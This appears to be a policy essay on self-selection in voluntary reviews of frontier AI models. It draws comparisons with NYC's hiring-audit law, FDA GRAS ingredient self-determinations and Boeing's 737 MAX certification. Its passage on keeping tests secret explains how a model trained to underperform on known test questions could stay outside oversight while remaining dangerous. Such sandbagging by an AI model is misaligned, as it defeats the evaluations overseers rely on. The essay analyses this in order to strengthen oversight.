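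One way to do that is to require a company to notify officials when a model first crosses the capability threshold, whatever the company plans to do with it. A rule that applied only once employees began using the model in their work would have missed the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was still testing the model. But a company can't know that a model has crossed the threshold until it tests the model, and if a positive result leads to government involvement, the company has a reason to test less. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that triggers based on dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for them.

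Reviewing every internal model for 30 days would also greatly slow research, since companies train many experimental models and discard most of them. A short confidential notice would be much less of a burden. Large companies can probably keep track of what they would have to report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it now monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

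### Publishing the weights

A developer can also leave the federal program by publishing a model's weights, because the framework reportedly covers only closed models. But every model is closed before release, since nobody outside the company has the weights. A developer that claims the exemption at that stage is relying on its plan to publish them. The published accounts of the framework don't cover what would happen if the developer later decided to sell access instead.

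Few companies would publish a model just to avoid a review. Anyone could then run it without paying the developer, and a company that makes its money by selling access would lose far more from that than from a month's delay. The exemption matters more for developers who already favor open models or haven't decided whether to publish.

The White House hasn't published its reasons for the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models after the alarm over Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the administration seems to fear a closed oligopoly more than Chinese competition. In the same article, Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because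 it depends on developers' cooperation. If Chinese developers won't cooperate, a program that included open models would mostly burden American ones.

The exemption for open models changes the result only for those strong enough to pass the classified threshold, because weaker models fall outside the program anyway. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that open models did not yet match the best American models, but being less advanced, and possibly less dangerous as a result, doesn't justify exempting them.

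The main argument against the exemption is that publishing weights is irreversible. Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in June, but a developer that has published its weights can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. More open models will probably become strong enough to matter. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable capabilities.

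The exemption might also help foreign competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Chan observed that many of the best open models are Chinese, so a policy that favors open models in general also favors Chinese ones.

The exemption spares American open-source developers a review, but it also denies them any benefit of having passed one. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source labs worry that frameworks like this one could entrench closed models that customers regard as "government-approved".

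Most arguments for the exemption concern Chinese models or models that people can already download. They give little reason to exempt a powerful American model from testing before its developer publishes the weights. The cost to small developers is a better reason, but it would fall only on those whose models exceeded the threshold, and the government could offer them a faster review. Officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to The Daily Signal.

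### Designating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by applying the trigger to companies. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office. In their example, a program would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimated that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act also uses spending, in tiers.

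A covered company might have to report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or using. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous. These requirements would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product, so it could no longer avoid them by distilling a model or using a second brand name. They would also cover unreleased models from the start.

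This approach can also deal with risks that don't belong to any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Reviewers might find little to worry about in either model alone, although the two together could be dangerous. The company might also let a spy steal a secret training method, and reviewing its models would not reveal the theft.

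The company would still have some discretion, because it would calculate its own spending and decide which new capabilities were "major". A developer that spent $1.6 billion could try to divide the work between two companies that spent $800 million each. Banking and labor law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such splits to be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Judgments about what to report would be harder to police, but officials would know which companies owed them a report and when. A company above the spending threshold couldn't avoid coverage by declining to test its models, although it might have less to report.

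Washington already has informal arrangements of this kind in CAISI's testing agreements and Anthropic's promise to coordinate on future models.

The main objection is that a spending threshold misses small companies with dangerous models. A startup could take a powerful open model, train it further on software flaws and sell the result as a hacking tool after spending $40 million, 4% of the amount in the example. As methods improve and more models become available to build on, more companies will be able to do this.

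Ball and Ramakrishnan reply to this objection that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had dangerous models, a separate set of company rules might cover them. If many people had such models, the government might have to restrict who could own and use them, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They also want society to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the risky systems behind the frontier.

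A law could combine the two approaches, covering every company that spends more than $1 billion and any smaller company whose model passes a capability threshold. Large developers would then gain little by arguing about what counts as a model, but smaller ones could still make all the arguments described above. Officials are also less likely to have heard of the smaller companies' models.

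## What self-selection does to comparison and oversight

A voluntary review produces test results only for the models that developers submit. Even if each result is accurate, the collection can mislead because the developers chose which models to include. This selection bias makes it hard to compare developers, and hard for an authority to notice which models are missing.

### The missing denominator

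Suppose developers A, B and C each build ten models in a year, and two of each developer's ten would fail a review. A submits only those two, because it is worried about them, and its failure rate is 100%. B submits eight models, including the two that fail, and its failure rate is 25%. C submits only the eight that pass, and its failure rate is 0%. The failure rates differ even though the three portfolios are equally safe.

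| Developer | Models built | Models that would fail | Models submitted | Failures found | Failure rate in the records | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 20% |
| C | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0% | 20% |

Developer A gave officials the two models they most needed to see, while C withheld both of its dangerous models, perhaps because a review of a risky model costs more. Yet a customer who ranked the developers by these records would put C first and A last.

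Officials can count failures and submissions, but they don't know how many models each developer built, which they need for a fair comparison. If every developer had to state its total, officials could calculate a range for its true failure rate by assuming first that all the unseen models would pass and then that all would fail. A's rate would lie between 20% and 100%, B's between 20% and 40%, and C's between 0% and 20%. All three ranges include 20%, so officials would know that the developers might be equally safe. Without the totals, they couldn't tell whether B had held back two models or two hundred, and its true rate could be almost anything.

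Trends are just as unreliable. Suppose officials start punishing omissions the next year, and each of the three developers submits all ten of its new models, two of which would again fail. A's failure rate falls from 100% to 20% and C's rises from 0% to 20%, though neither has changed how it builds models. C's safety record appears to get much worse in the year the program starts to work.

Pooling the developers' results doesn't solve the problem either. In the first year, officials found four failures in 18 submissions, or 22%, which is close to the true rate only because A's and C's choices happened to offset each other. If A had submitted nothing, the figure would have been 12.5%. The federal program's framework also exempts the lower-cost open models that Dahlkamp and colleagues described, so no tally of its reviews could measure risk across the industry.

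### Different thresholds and different stages

Even complete totals would not allow a fair comparison if companies used different thresholds. Suppose one company classifies a model as dangerous if it scores at least 50 on a hacking test, and another sets the threshold at 70. Only the first would classify a model that scores 60 as dangerous. The more cautious company would then report a larger number of dangerous models, even if the two companies' models were equally capable.

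The scores also depend on decisions that each company makes. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task in a capability test, the testers couldn't tell from the refusal alone whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes.

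Suppose a model faces 100 dangerous tasks, completes 40, refuses 30, and tries but fails at the other 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if they are left out. With a threshold of 50%, the model would fall below the line only if refusals counted as failures.

Martino Lena considers OpenAI's choice defensible because it risks overstating the model's abilities rather than understating them. But another company could defend a different choice, and a reader who saw only the two companies' final scores would compare them as if they measured the same thing. Martino Lena says OpenAI partly disclosed the choice but didn't distinguish it from a technical one.

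Release decisions vary in the same way. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. A competitor might have decided not to release a similar model. Both companies could truthfully report that they had stayed within their own limits.

A developer's record also depends on when it submits a model. Suppose one developer submits a model that fails twice, then fixes the problems and passes on the third try. Its record shows two failures. A competitor that found and fixed the same problems privately before submitting its model has a perfect record. The federal order allows both approaches because a company can ask about a model still under development. To compare the two developers, officials would have to record which version they tested each time and count only the final one.

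Sometimes the missing result is for an important model. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and that a few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Either decision could have been made in good faith, but anyone using the institute's pre-release tests to follow Anthropic's progress would have no result for Mythos 5.1 because of the company's choice.

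Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such judgments, from identifying risks to monitoring a model on the market. Developers would record their decision and reasons at each point. The office could then see which companies made unusual choices without prescribing the right ones. This would help with thresholds and scoring methods, but a developer's reasons for testing one model in a certain way would give the office no information about a model the developer never brought forward.

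### Conclusions that survive

Self-selection does not invalidate a finding about a single tested model. If reviewers watch a model break into a simulated company network, the model can do that, whatever other models its developer built or held back. The result also proves that at least one model in the industry has the ability, which may be all a hospital's security team needs to know.

Negative findings are weaker because testers may not have tried hard enough or may have used the wrong test. GPT-5.3-Codex did well on OpenAI's simulated attacks but failed an outside laboratory's, so someone who had seen only the second result would have underestimated the model.

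Readers can also reasonably compare two models that were given the same test under the same conditions. The comparison doesn't extend to the companies that made them, because each company may have submitted its best or its worst model. Ranking developers, following a trend or estimating risk across the industry requires information about the models that nobody submitted. A developer could supply that information by submitting all its models, or officials could choose models at random from a complete list.

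### New York's law on hiring software

Outsiders can't yet measure how many models the federal review misses. New York City has a law with a similar weakness, and outside researchers have been able to study it.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited every year for race and gender bias. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The employer judges whether its software is covered. The city's rules cover software if the employer relies only on its score, gives that score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a human.

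Coverage therefore depends on what managers do with the score. If two employers lease the same software, one that ranks applicants by the score alone is covered, while one that gives the score a weight of 30% and the interview 40% is not. An applicant can't see the difference, and the second employer has done nothing wrong. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

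For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices that the law requires. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers from a list of mostly companies that had hired the university's graduates or were leading providers of internships. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and job listings as an applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

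The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. These figures may not be typical of the city, because Cornell graduates tend to take professional jobs. The researchers also added to their list employers from an earlier search for published audits, which probably raised the share with an audit.

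The more important problem was that outsiders couldn't tell whether an employer without a visible audit was breaking the law, a situation the researchers call null compliance. The employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its software wasn't covered, or might still be looking for an auditor. It could also have kept an unfavorable audit to itself, posted one where nobody could find it, or sent its notice to applicants by email. The study found no audit for 253 employers with jobs in the city, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been breaking the law.

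Asking the employers helped only a little. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and the researchers had no way to check. One employer said it used covered tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York. If that is true, the law had reduced the use of automated hiring, which some of its supporters would count as a success. But outsiders couldn't distinguish that employer from one that was ignoring the law.

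The researchers also couldn't treat the 18 published audits as a count of covered employers. One company posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software wasn't covered. It may have been cautious, or it may have wanted credit for an audit without admitting that it was required to do one.

The published results looked good. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If an employer selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8.

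Auditors interviewed for a companion study, however, thought many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, would have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of one employer that, before their search began, had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer didn't answer their questions and may have stopped using the software.

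The interviews don't provide a rate, and people who sell audits may have reasons to think the market needs them. Still, the incentives are consistent with the interviews. A company that failed to publish risked a fine of up to $547,500 a year, by the researchers' calculation, while publishing a bad audit could supply evidence for a much more expensive discrimination suit. *Null Compliance* treats the good results as consistent with selective publication but doesn't claim to prove it.

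Even published audits can have gaps, because the city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. One in five ratios was missing for this reason. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups, so the audits provided the least information about some of the people the law was meant to protect.

The researchers mainly recommend taking most of the decision about coverage away from employers. A law could cover any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer does with the result. Employers would file their audits in one public place and the same format. An outsider still might not know who used the software, but an employer whose tool ranked applicants could no longer leave the program by describing its hiring process differently.

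### What the State Comptroller found

The Cornell students had no power to demand records. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, but *Null Compliance* found that the law gave the department no power to start investigations or compel disclosure, so the department depended on complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find missing audits, because an applicant who doesn't know that software produced a score has no reason to complain about it.

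In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's enforcement, which he called "ineffective". His team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers and vendors. The department had found one instance and received only two complaints. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling it, and 75% of their calls went to the wrong place, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

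The 17 instances were potential violations, and one company could account for more than one of them, so they don't show that half the companies broke the law. But the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department's low count was due more to how it searched for violations than to how employers behaved. Someone who read only the department's results would have thought compliance was nearly perfect.

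The city committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells bias audits, so it benefits when employers expect tougher enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department also had more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had come from the Federal Trade Commission with a more aggressive approach. More staff should help the department find missing audits, but they would still have to establish, one employer at a time, how much weight managers gave to a score.

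### Who can check the federal program

Federal officials face the same uncertainty when they hear nothing about a model. Its developer may know it falls below the threshold, may have wrongly guessed that it does, may never have seen the framework, or may have chosen to stay out. Because the program is voluntary, a developer can leave out even a model that clearly passes the threshold without breaking any rule.

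Unlike the New York department, the NSA can test a model that is already on the market without waiting for a complaint or a submission. It could therefore test a random sample of unsubmitted models to estimate how many the program misses. Suppose developers release 30 models in a year without submitting them, and the NSA tests ten at random and finds that two cross the threshold. The best estimate is that six of the 30 do. With so few tests, the true number could easily be as low as three or as high as ten, but even this rough estimate would be far better than none.

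This wouldn't find dangerous models that companies keep for internal use, and it would come too late for a review before release. Outsiders also might never learn the result, because the order (Federal Register, 2026) lets officials decide whether to share assessments, even with researchers.

Congress has the strongest tools for checking the agencies, since it can hold hearings, demand documents and ask for classified briefings. In July the Congressional Research Service warned lawmakers that the program could have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if officials defined covered models too narrowly. It also noted that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not produced public results or included every frontier company. Congress therefore has no complete set of earlier tests to compare with the new program's results.

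Some members of Congress have publicly asked for more basic information. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 6 that two Democratic senators wanted to know how much influence the industry had over the framework. An answer would help them judge whether companies had shaped the definition to suit their own models. A classified briefing could reveal which models officials had examined. But the agencies can't brief anyone on models they don't know about, so Congress would have to question developers as well.

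Courts are better suited to correcting officials who wrongly label a model than developers who leave out a dangerous one. A company that thinks its model was wrongly labeled knows about the label and has money at stake, even if it would struggle to win. When a developer leaves out a dangerous model, the people at risk probably don't know. A competitor or campaign group that suspected an omission and sued would have to show that the developer had broken a rule, and the order imposes no rules on developers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review when the government restricts a model. That would protect developers from officials, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to challenge a developer's decision to leave a model out.

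Competitors have the skill to spot an omission. They can buy access to each other's models and run their own hacking tests, and those that attended the August briefing know roughly what officials are looking for. But they can't see the threshold or whether the other company has already gone through a review. A small developer that wasn't invited knows even less. In New York, by contrast, an employer could read the law and look for a rival's audit online.

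The public knows the least. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that in August the White House would not even disclose who had seen the framework. Anyone repeating the Cornell study with AI developers would get a null result for every company that hadn't chosen to announce its review. The announcements would also be a selected sample, since a company is more likely to publicize a review that went well.

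Secrecy also makes it hard to investigate favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The center, which strongly opposes the administration, presents both cases as hypothetical and has no evidence that either has happened. But even if the administration has treated everyone fairly, it would have trouble proving it, because it has published neither the criteria nor the decisions.

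### The security case for secrecy

Secrecy is most justified for the tests themselves, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do badly on them while leaving its other hacking abilities intact. The model would then stay outside the program and still be dangerous. Even if nobody intends to cheat, a measurement tends to become less reliable once a decision depends on it, particularly near the cutoff.

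A classified test can also include unfixed flaws in real systems. Attackers could use a published test to find those flaws, and might learn which forms of attack worry the government most. The exact threshold is sensitive because a foreign intelligence service could use it to judge whether its own models had reached the level that American officials consider dangerous. Thieves could use the list of covered models to decide which weights to steal. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets.

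None of this is much of a reason to hide the framework's procedures, which the White House hasn't classified. A hacker gains little from knowing how a company requests a determination, how long officials have to answer or who hears a complaint. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* focuses its criticism on the benchmark, where the security argument for secrecy is strongest. The case for publishing the rules around the benchmark is better, because developers need them to decide whether to come forward.

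The government could also publish totals for how many determinations developers have requested, how many models have qualified and how many developers have withdrawn. With only a handful of companies in the program, competitors might work out which company a number referred to, so officials might have to wait a year before publishing it. The totals wouldn't include unsubmitted models. But if developers also reported how many models they had built, an outsider could calculate ranges like those for A, B and C without seeing any test questions.

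Publishing more would have a drawback even if no secrets leaked, because a clear public definition would let a developer design a model to fall just outside it. A developer that has to guess might submit the model to be safe, but it might also stay out, and officials can't tell how often that happens.

### Independent assessors

Officials could keep the tests secret and still let someone outside the NSA check how the agency uses them. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed this in October in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It is concerned that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch an error. That criticism depends on the usual reading of the order, which gives the director both jobs.

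Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose assessors from the federally funded research and development centers, which work for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. An assessor would examine a model after its developer came forward, and federal officials with security clearances would make the final decision. The federation compares this with FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services.

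The centers' agreements limit outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They also already have secure buildings and technical staff, so adding another step would cost less. The federation admits that the step would take time. The step wouldn't make the tests public, so most of the security case for secrecy would still hold.

The centers' independence from the government is more doubtful. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. The federation also counts their working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as a qualification. A center might hesitate to point out an important client's mistake. A requirement to send disagreements to Congress, in classified form if necessary, would make them harder to ignore.

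The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to covered models. The criteria would be based on what an organization does, such as running a power grid. An outsider could then ask whether a political party's national committee belonged on the list. This would address the first of the Center for American Progress's examples fairly directly.

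Assessors could catch a mistake about a model that officials had examined, and using the same methods for every developer would make the results easier to compare. But the proposal places assessors between the developer and the deciding agency, so they would start work only after a developer submits a model. To find models that developers had left out, assessors would need an additional task, such as testing a random selection of unsubmitted models already on the market.

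## Food ingredients and aircraft: self-classification with little outside review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with products that companies don't submit for review for almost seventy years. In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval before adding new substances to food, but exempted any substance "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. A company can decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. This is the closest match to the federal AI review among older programs, because in both cases officials may never hear of a product that its maker doesn't submit.

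### How an ingredient skips approval

Suppose a company wants to put a new plant protein in a frozen meal. If it treats the protein as a food additive, it has to petition the FDA and wait for approval. If it concludes that the protein is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), it can start selling the meal.

The legal test is demanding. According to FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, an ingredient can qualify through common use in food before 1958 or through scientific evidence as good as that required for an additive. The main studies behind that evidence ordinarily have to be published, and qualified experts must generally agree that the ingredient is safe for its intended use, so a company can't rely on a secret study.

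The company collects the studies and has an employee, a consultant or a panel of experts judge them. It may then send the FDA a notice explaining its conclusion. Once the FDA accepts the notice for filing, it has 180 days to reply, according to the National Agricultural Law Center. At best, the FDA sends a letter stating that it has no questions. The letter isn't an approval, and the FDA can later rescind it. A company that skips the notice can sell the ingredient without any outsider checking its work.

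If a company wrongly concludes that an ingredient is GRAS and no other exemption applies, the ingredient is an unapproved additive, and selling food that contains it is illegal. The food system is therefore legally stricter than the executive order on AI, under which a developer can leave out a covered model without breaking the law.

### Voluntary notices

Before the notices existed, a company that wanted official support could petition the FDA to affirm that an ingredient was GRAS, but the process was slow. In 1997 the FDA proposed the simpler voluntary notice. It began accepting notices under a pilot program the next year but didn't finalize the rule until 2016.

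In February 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA's oversight did not ensure the safety of all new GRAS determinations because the agency reviewed only those that companies chose to submit. The GAO recommended that the FDA require basic information about every determination, including the ingredient's identity and intended uses.

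The FDA kept the notices voluntary in the 2016 rule. It conceded that it lacked "express statutory authority" to require them but left open whether it had the power anyway. The Center for Food Safety and other advocacy groups sued, arguing that the FDA had unlawfully handed its job to manufacturers. In September 2021 a federal judge in New York upheld the rule. The law didn't require companies to notify the FDA, and the agency could still act against an ingredient if it disagreed with the company's conclusion.

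But the FDA has to know about an ingredient before it can disagree. The judge found the rule legal but did not decide whether it worked well.

### What the notices leave out

By March 2025 the FDA had filed 1,309 notices and finished with 1,215 of them, according to *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, its economic analysis of a rule it proposed in 2026. Of those 1,215, it had no questions about 961 (79%) and found that 23 (2%) didn't support the company's conclusion. It stopped evaluating the other 231 at the company's request.

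Some of those companies may have wanted to do more research, while others may have realized they were about to get a bad answer. Because the notice is voluntary, a company that withdraws it can still rely on its own conclusion and sell the ingredient, much as an AI developer can withdraw from the federal review.

Nobody knows how many ingredients have reached the market without a notice. The FDA assumes the number is between 1,000 and 3,000, and it takes the lower figure from a 2011 study that relied partly on interviews with the industry. If each notice represents one ingredient, companies have told the FDA about between 30% and 57% of the total. The total excludes 1,740 flavorings that an industry association's experts have judged to be GRAS, which the FDA knows about because the association publishes its decisions.

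The FDA estimated the cost of its proposal by assuming that ingredients it hasn't been notified about are similar to those it has. This assumption may be good enough for estimating translation costs, but it would be risky for judging safety, since a company with weak evidence has more reason to avoid a review.

The FDA had no questions about 81% of the human food notices it finished reviewing, but only 52% of the animal food notices. Feed makers with weak evidence might be more likely to notify the FDA because they gain less by not doing so. The FDA observes that some state feed regulators don't recognize a company's private conclusion that an ingredient is safe. But a different part of the agency handles animal food notices, so stricter reviewers could also explain the gap. The animal food figure is also based on only 71 notices.

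### Who judged the ingredients

Tom Neltner and colleagues at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit, studied who made the safety judgments in 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012 (summarized in Pew's *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews*, 2013). An employee of the manufacturer made the judgment in about 22% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer had picked in another 13%, and an expert panel the manufacturer or its consultant had chosen in the remaining 64%.

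The Food Packaging Forum (2013) reported that at least one of the same ten people served on 225 of the 290 panels, and that one person served on 128. No independent third party selected the experts in any of the 451 cases.

A judgment made under a conflict of interest can still be correct. A company's own toxicologist may know an ingredient better than anyone else, and relatively few experts may do this kind of work. NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* notes that several food safety experts challenged the study. The study's figures show who made the decisions, but they don't measure how many ingredients were unsafe.

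The study also covers only conclusions that companies chose to show the FDA. The conclusions they did not share could have involved better panels, worse panels or none. A later study, *Out of balance*, found that up to 39% of the safety decisions in its sample involved neither a panel nor a third party, even though FDA guidance recommended panels.

### Tara flour

In spring 2022 the American meal delivery company Daily Harvest was selling frozen lentil and leek crumbles made with tara flour, which comes from the seeds of a plant grown in Peru. Customers began to fall ill in April, some with signs of liver trouble such as jaundice and dark urine. In June the FDA received complaints and the company recalled the product. By mid-October there were 393 reports from 39 states, including 133 hospitalizations but no deaths, according to *Recent Use of Novel Data Streams During Foodborne Illness Cluster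 Investigations*.

Daily Harvest's investigation identified tara flour as a possible cause of the outbreak. The FDA tested samples of the crumbles without significant findings, and FDA (2024) reported no evidence that the flour had caused the outbreak. In May 2024, almost two years after the recall, the FDA announced that it did not consider tara flour GRAS because there was too little data and no history of safe use. Using it in food was therefore unlawful whether or not it had made anyone ill.

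The FDA now uses tara flour as an example of why voluntary notices aren't enough, though it isn't clear that anyone had made a GRAS determination. Marler Blog's *FDA's New GRAS Rule Cites Tara Flour* (2026), by a lawyer whose firm represented 339 of the people who fell ill, reports that the agency asked the company for records of one and received none. The flour went from a mill in Peru to an importer in Colorado and then to a manufacturer in Minnesota, and perhaps each company assumed that another had checked it.

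A self-designation program can fail because a company makes a biased decision, or because no one realizes there is a decision to make. The second failure is more likely when several companies contribute to a product, as they can with an AI model and its tools.

### The industry's defense

The basic argument for GRAS is that the FDA shouldn't have to approve vinegar, baking powder and every other familiar ingredient. Self-determination also lets companies introduce new ingredients without a long wait, and they remain legally responsible for safety. According to PetfoodIndustry, the American Feed Industry Association warned against eliminating the pathway, saying it had helped provide safe ingredients and proper nutrition for decades.

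That record is hard to check. An ingredient that makes people violently ill within days will probably attract attention, as the crumbles did. If an ingredient slightly raises the risk of a common disease over twenty years, doctors are unlikely to connect the two, particularly when nobody has a complete list of the ingredients in the food supply.

In *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule* (2026), Todd Harrison and Thomas Smith, lawyers who advise food companies, oppose compulsory notices, arguing that the FDA often has enough information but doesn't act on it. The agency identified delta-8 THC, a compound related to the main intoxicant in cannabis and itself intoxicating, as an unsafe food additive but issued only warning letters. It also put ashwagandha, a herb popular in supplements, on an import alert without taking enforcement action inside the United States.

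They also doubt that the FDA could handle more notices. They write that when the agency required companies to notify it of certain health-related claims, it was soon overwhelmed and left the notices in a database that officials rarely reviewed. The FDA now proposes to extend its maximum review time for GRAS notices from 270 days to 360.

Their examples are good evidence that information isn't sufficient, but not that it is unnecessary. The FDA can't warn anyone about an ingredient it doesn't know exists. Even a database that officials rarely open could help them after an outbreak, when they need to quickly identify other products with the same ingredient.

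### The attempt to require notices

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. directed the FDA to explore making companies report their GRAS conclusions, according to NCC Washington Report (2026). The FDA published its proposal on August 11, 2026. Companies would still decide for themselves whether an ingredient was GRAS, but they would have to notify the FDA, and the notices would go into a public inventory. The proposal has exceptions, including one for ingredients the FDA has already authorized.

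A company could start selling an ingredient before notifying the FDA and keep selling it while the agency reviewed the notice. During the first year, companies could use a shorter form for ingredients already on the market. The form would cover what the ingredient was, how companies used it and whether it had been on sale, but not the evidence that it was safe.

The penalty for not notifying the FDA is weak. The agency would consider a missing notice as one factor in deciding which ingredients to review after they reach the market, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). Harrison and Smith point out that the FDA can't apply this factor until it finds both the ingredient and the missing notice. They expect careful companies to submit notices and those with the weakest evidence not to.

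The earlier inequality gives the same result. A notice takes about 180 hours to prepare and can lead to a public letter finding the evidence inadequate, so c is substantial for a company with a doubtful ingredient. The chance of a challenge (p) and the loss from one (s) would remain low. But this is a better argument for a stronger penalty than for keeping notices voluntary. JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS* explains that a Senate bill would provide one by treating an unlisted GRAS ingredient as adulterated.

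The FDA expects its rule to cost $10.5 million to $11.7 million a year. It couldn't estimate the benefits because it has too little data on the harm from improperly classified ingredients. It lacks that data partly because companies haven't had to report these ingredients, and the lack of data makes a reporting requirement harder to justify.

Opponents may challenge the rule in court. The FDA would have to explain why it now has a power it was unsure of in 2016, and it can no longer count on judges deferring to its reading of the law.

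The rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would have another 18 months to comply, so a rule published in June 2027 wouldn't bind anyone until early 2029. *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule* (Beach, 2026) reports that the FDA extended the original comment deadline of December 9, 2026 because manufacturers wanted more time. In late 2026, a company could still put a new ingredient on the market without telling the FDA.

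### AI models compared with ingredients

The problem that applies most directly to AI is the lack of a count of unreported ingredients. After almost seventy years, the FDA has only a rough estimate of how many there are, and the top of its range is three times the bottom. Officials reviewing AI models could avoid this by asking developers for a short notice of each model they decide not to submit, with the reason. Receiving too many notices is much less of a concern for AI, at least if the program covers only the largest developers. The FDA estimates that about 1,700 companies make GRAS ingredients, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the AI frontier.

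The findings about expert panels are relevant too, since AI developers often choose their own outside testers. A tester that depends on a few large developers for work could face the same pressure as a toxicologist who sits on many panels. But Neltner and colleagues studied food companies, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often this happens in AI.

An ingredient legally qualifies as GRAS only if published evidence and expert opinion support its safety, so an outsider who learns of the company's conclusion can dispute it. The AI threshold, by contrast, is secret, and a developer can stay out of the program by concluding that its model isn't capable enough to be covered, whether or not the model is safe.

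An ingredient also changes much less than an AI model. A flavoring that a company correctly judged safe ten years ago is still the same chemical, although people may eat more of it or scientists may learn something new about it. AI models keep changing, so a single notice for each one would probably not be enough.

### How Boeing described the 737 MAX's software

A manufacturer can't put an airliner into service in the United States without certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so Boeing could not exclude the 737 MAX. But the FAA can't examine every part of an aircraft in equal depth. It concentrates on what seems new or dangerous and delegates much of the other work to authorized employees of the manufacturer. Boeing's description of the 737 MAX influenced which work the FAA kept and which it delegated.

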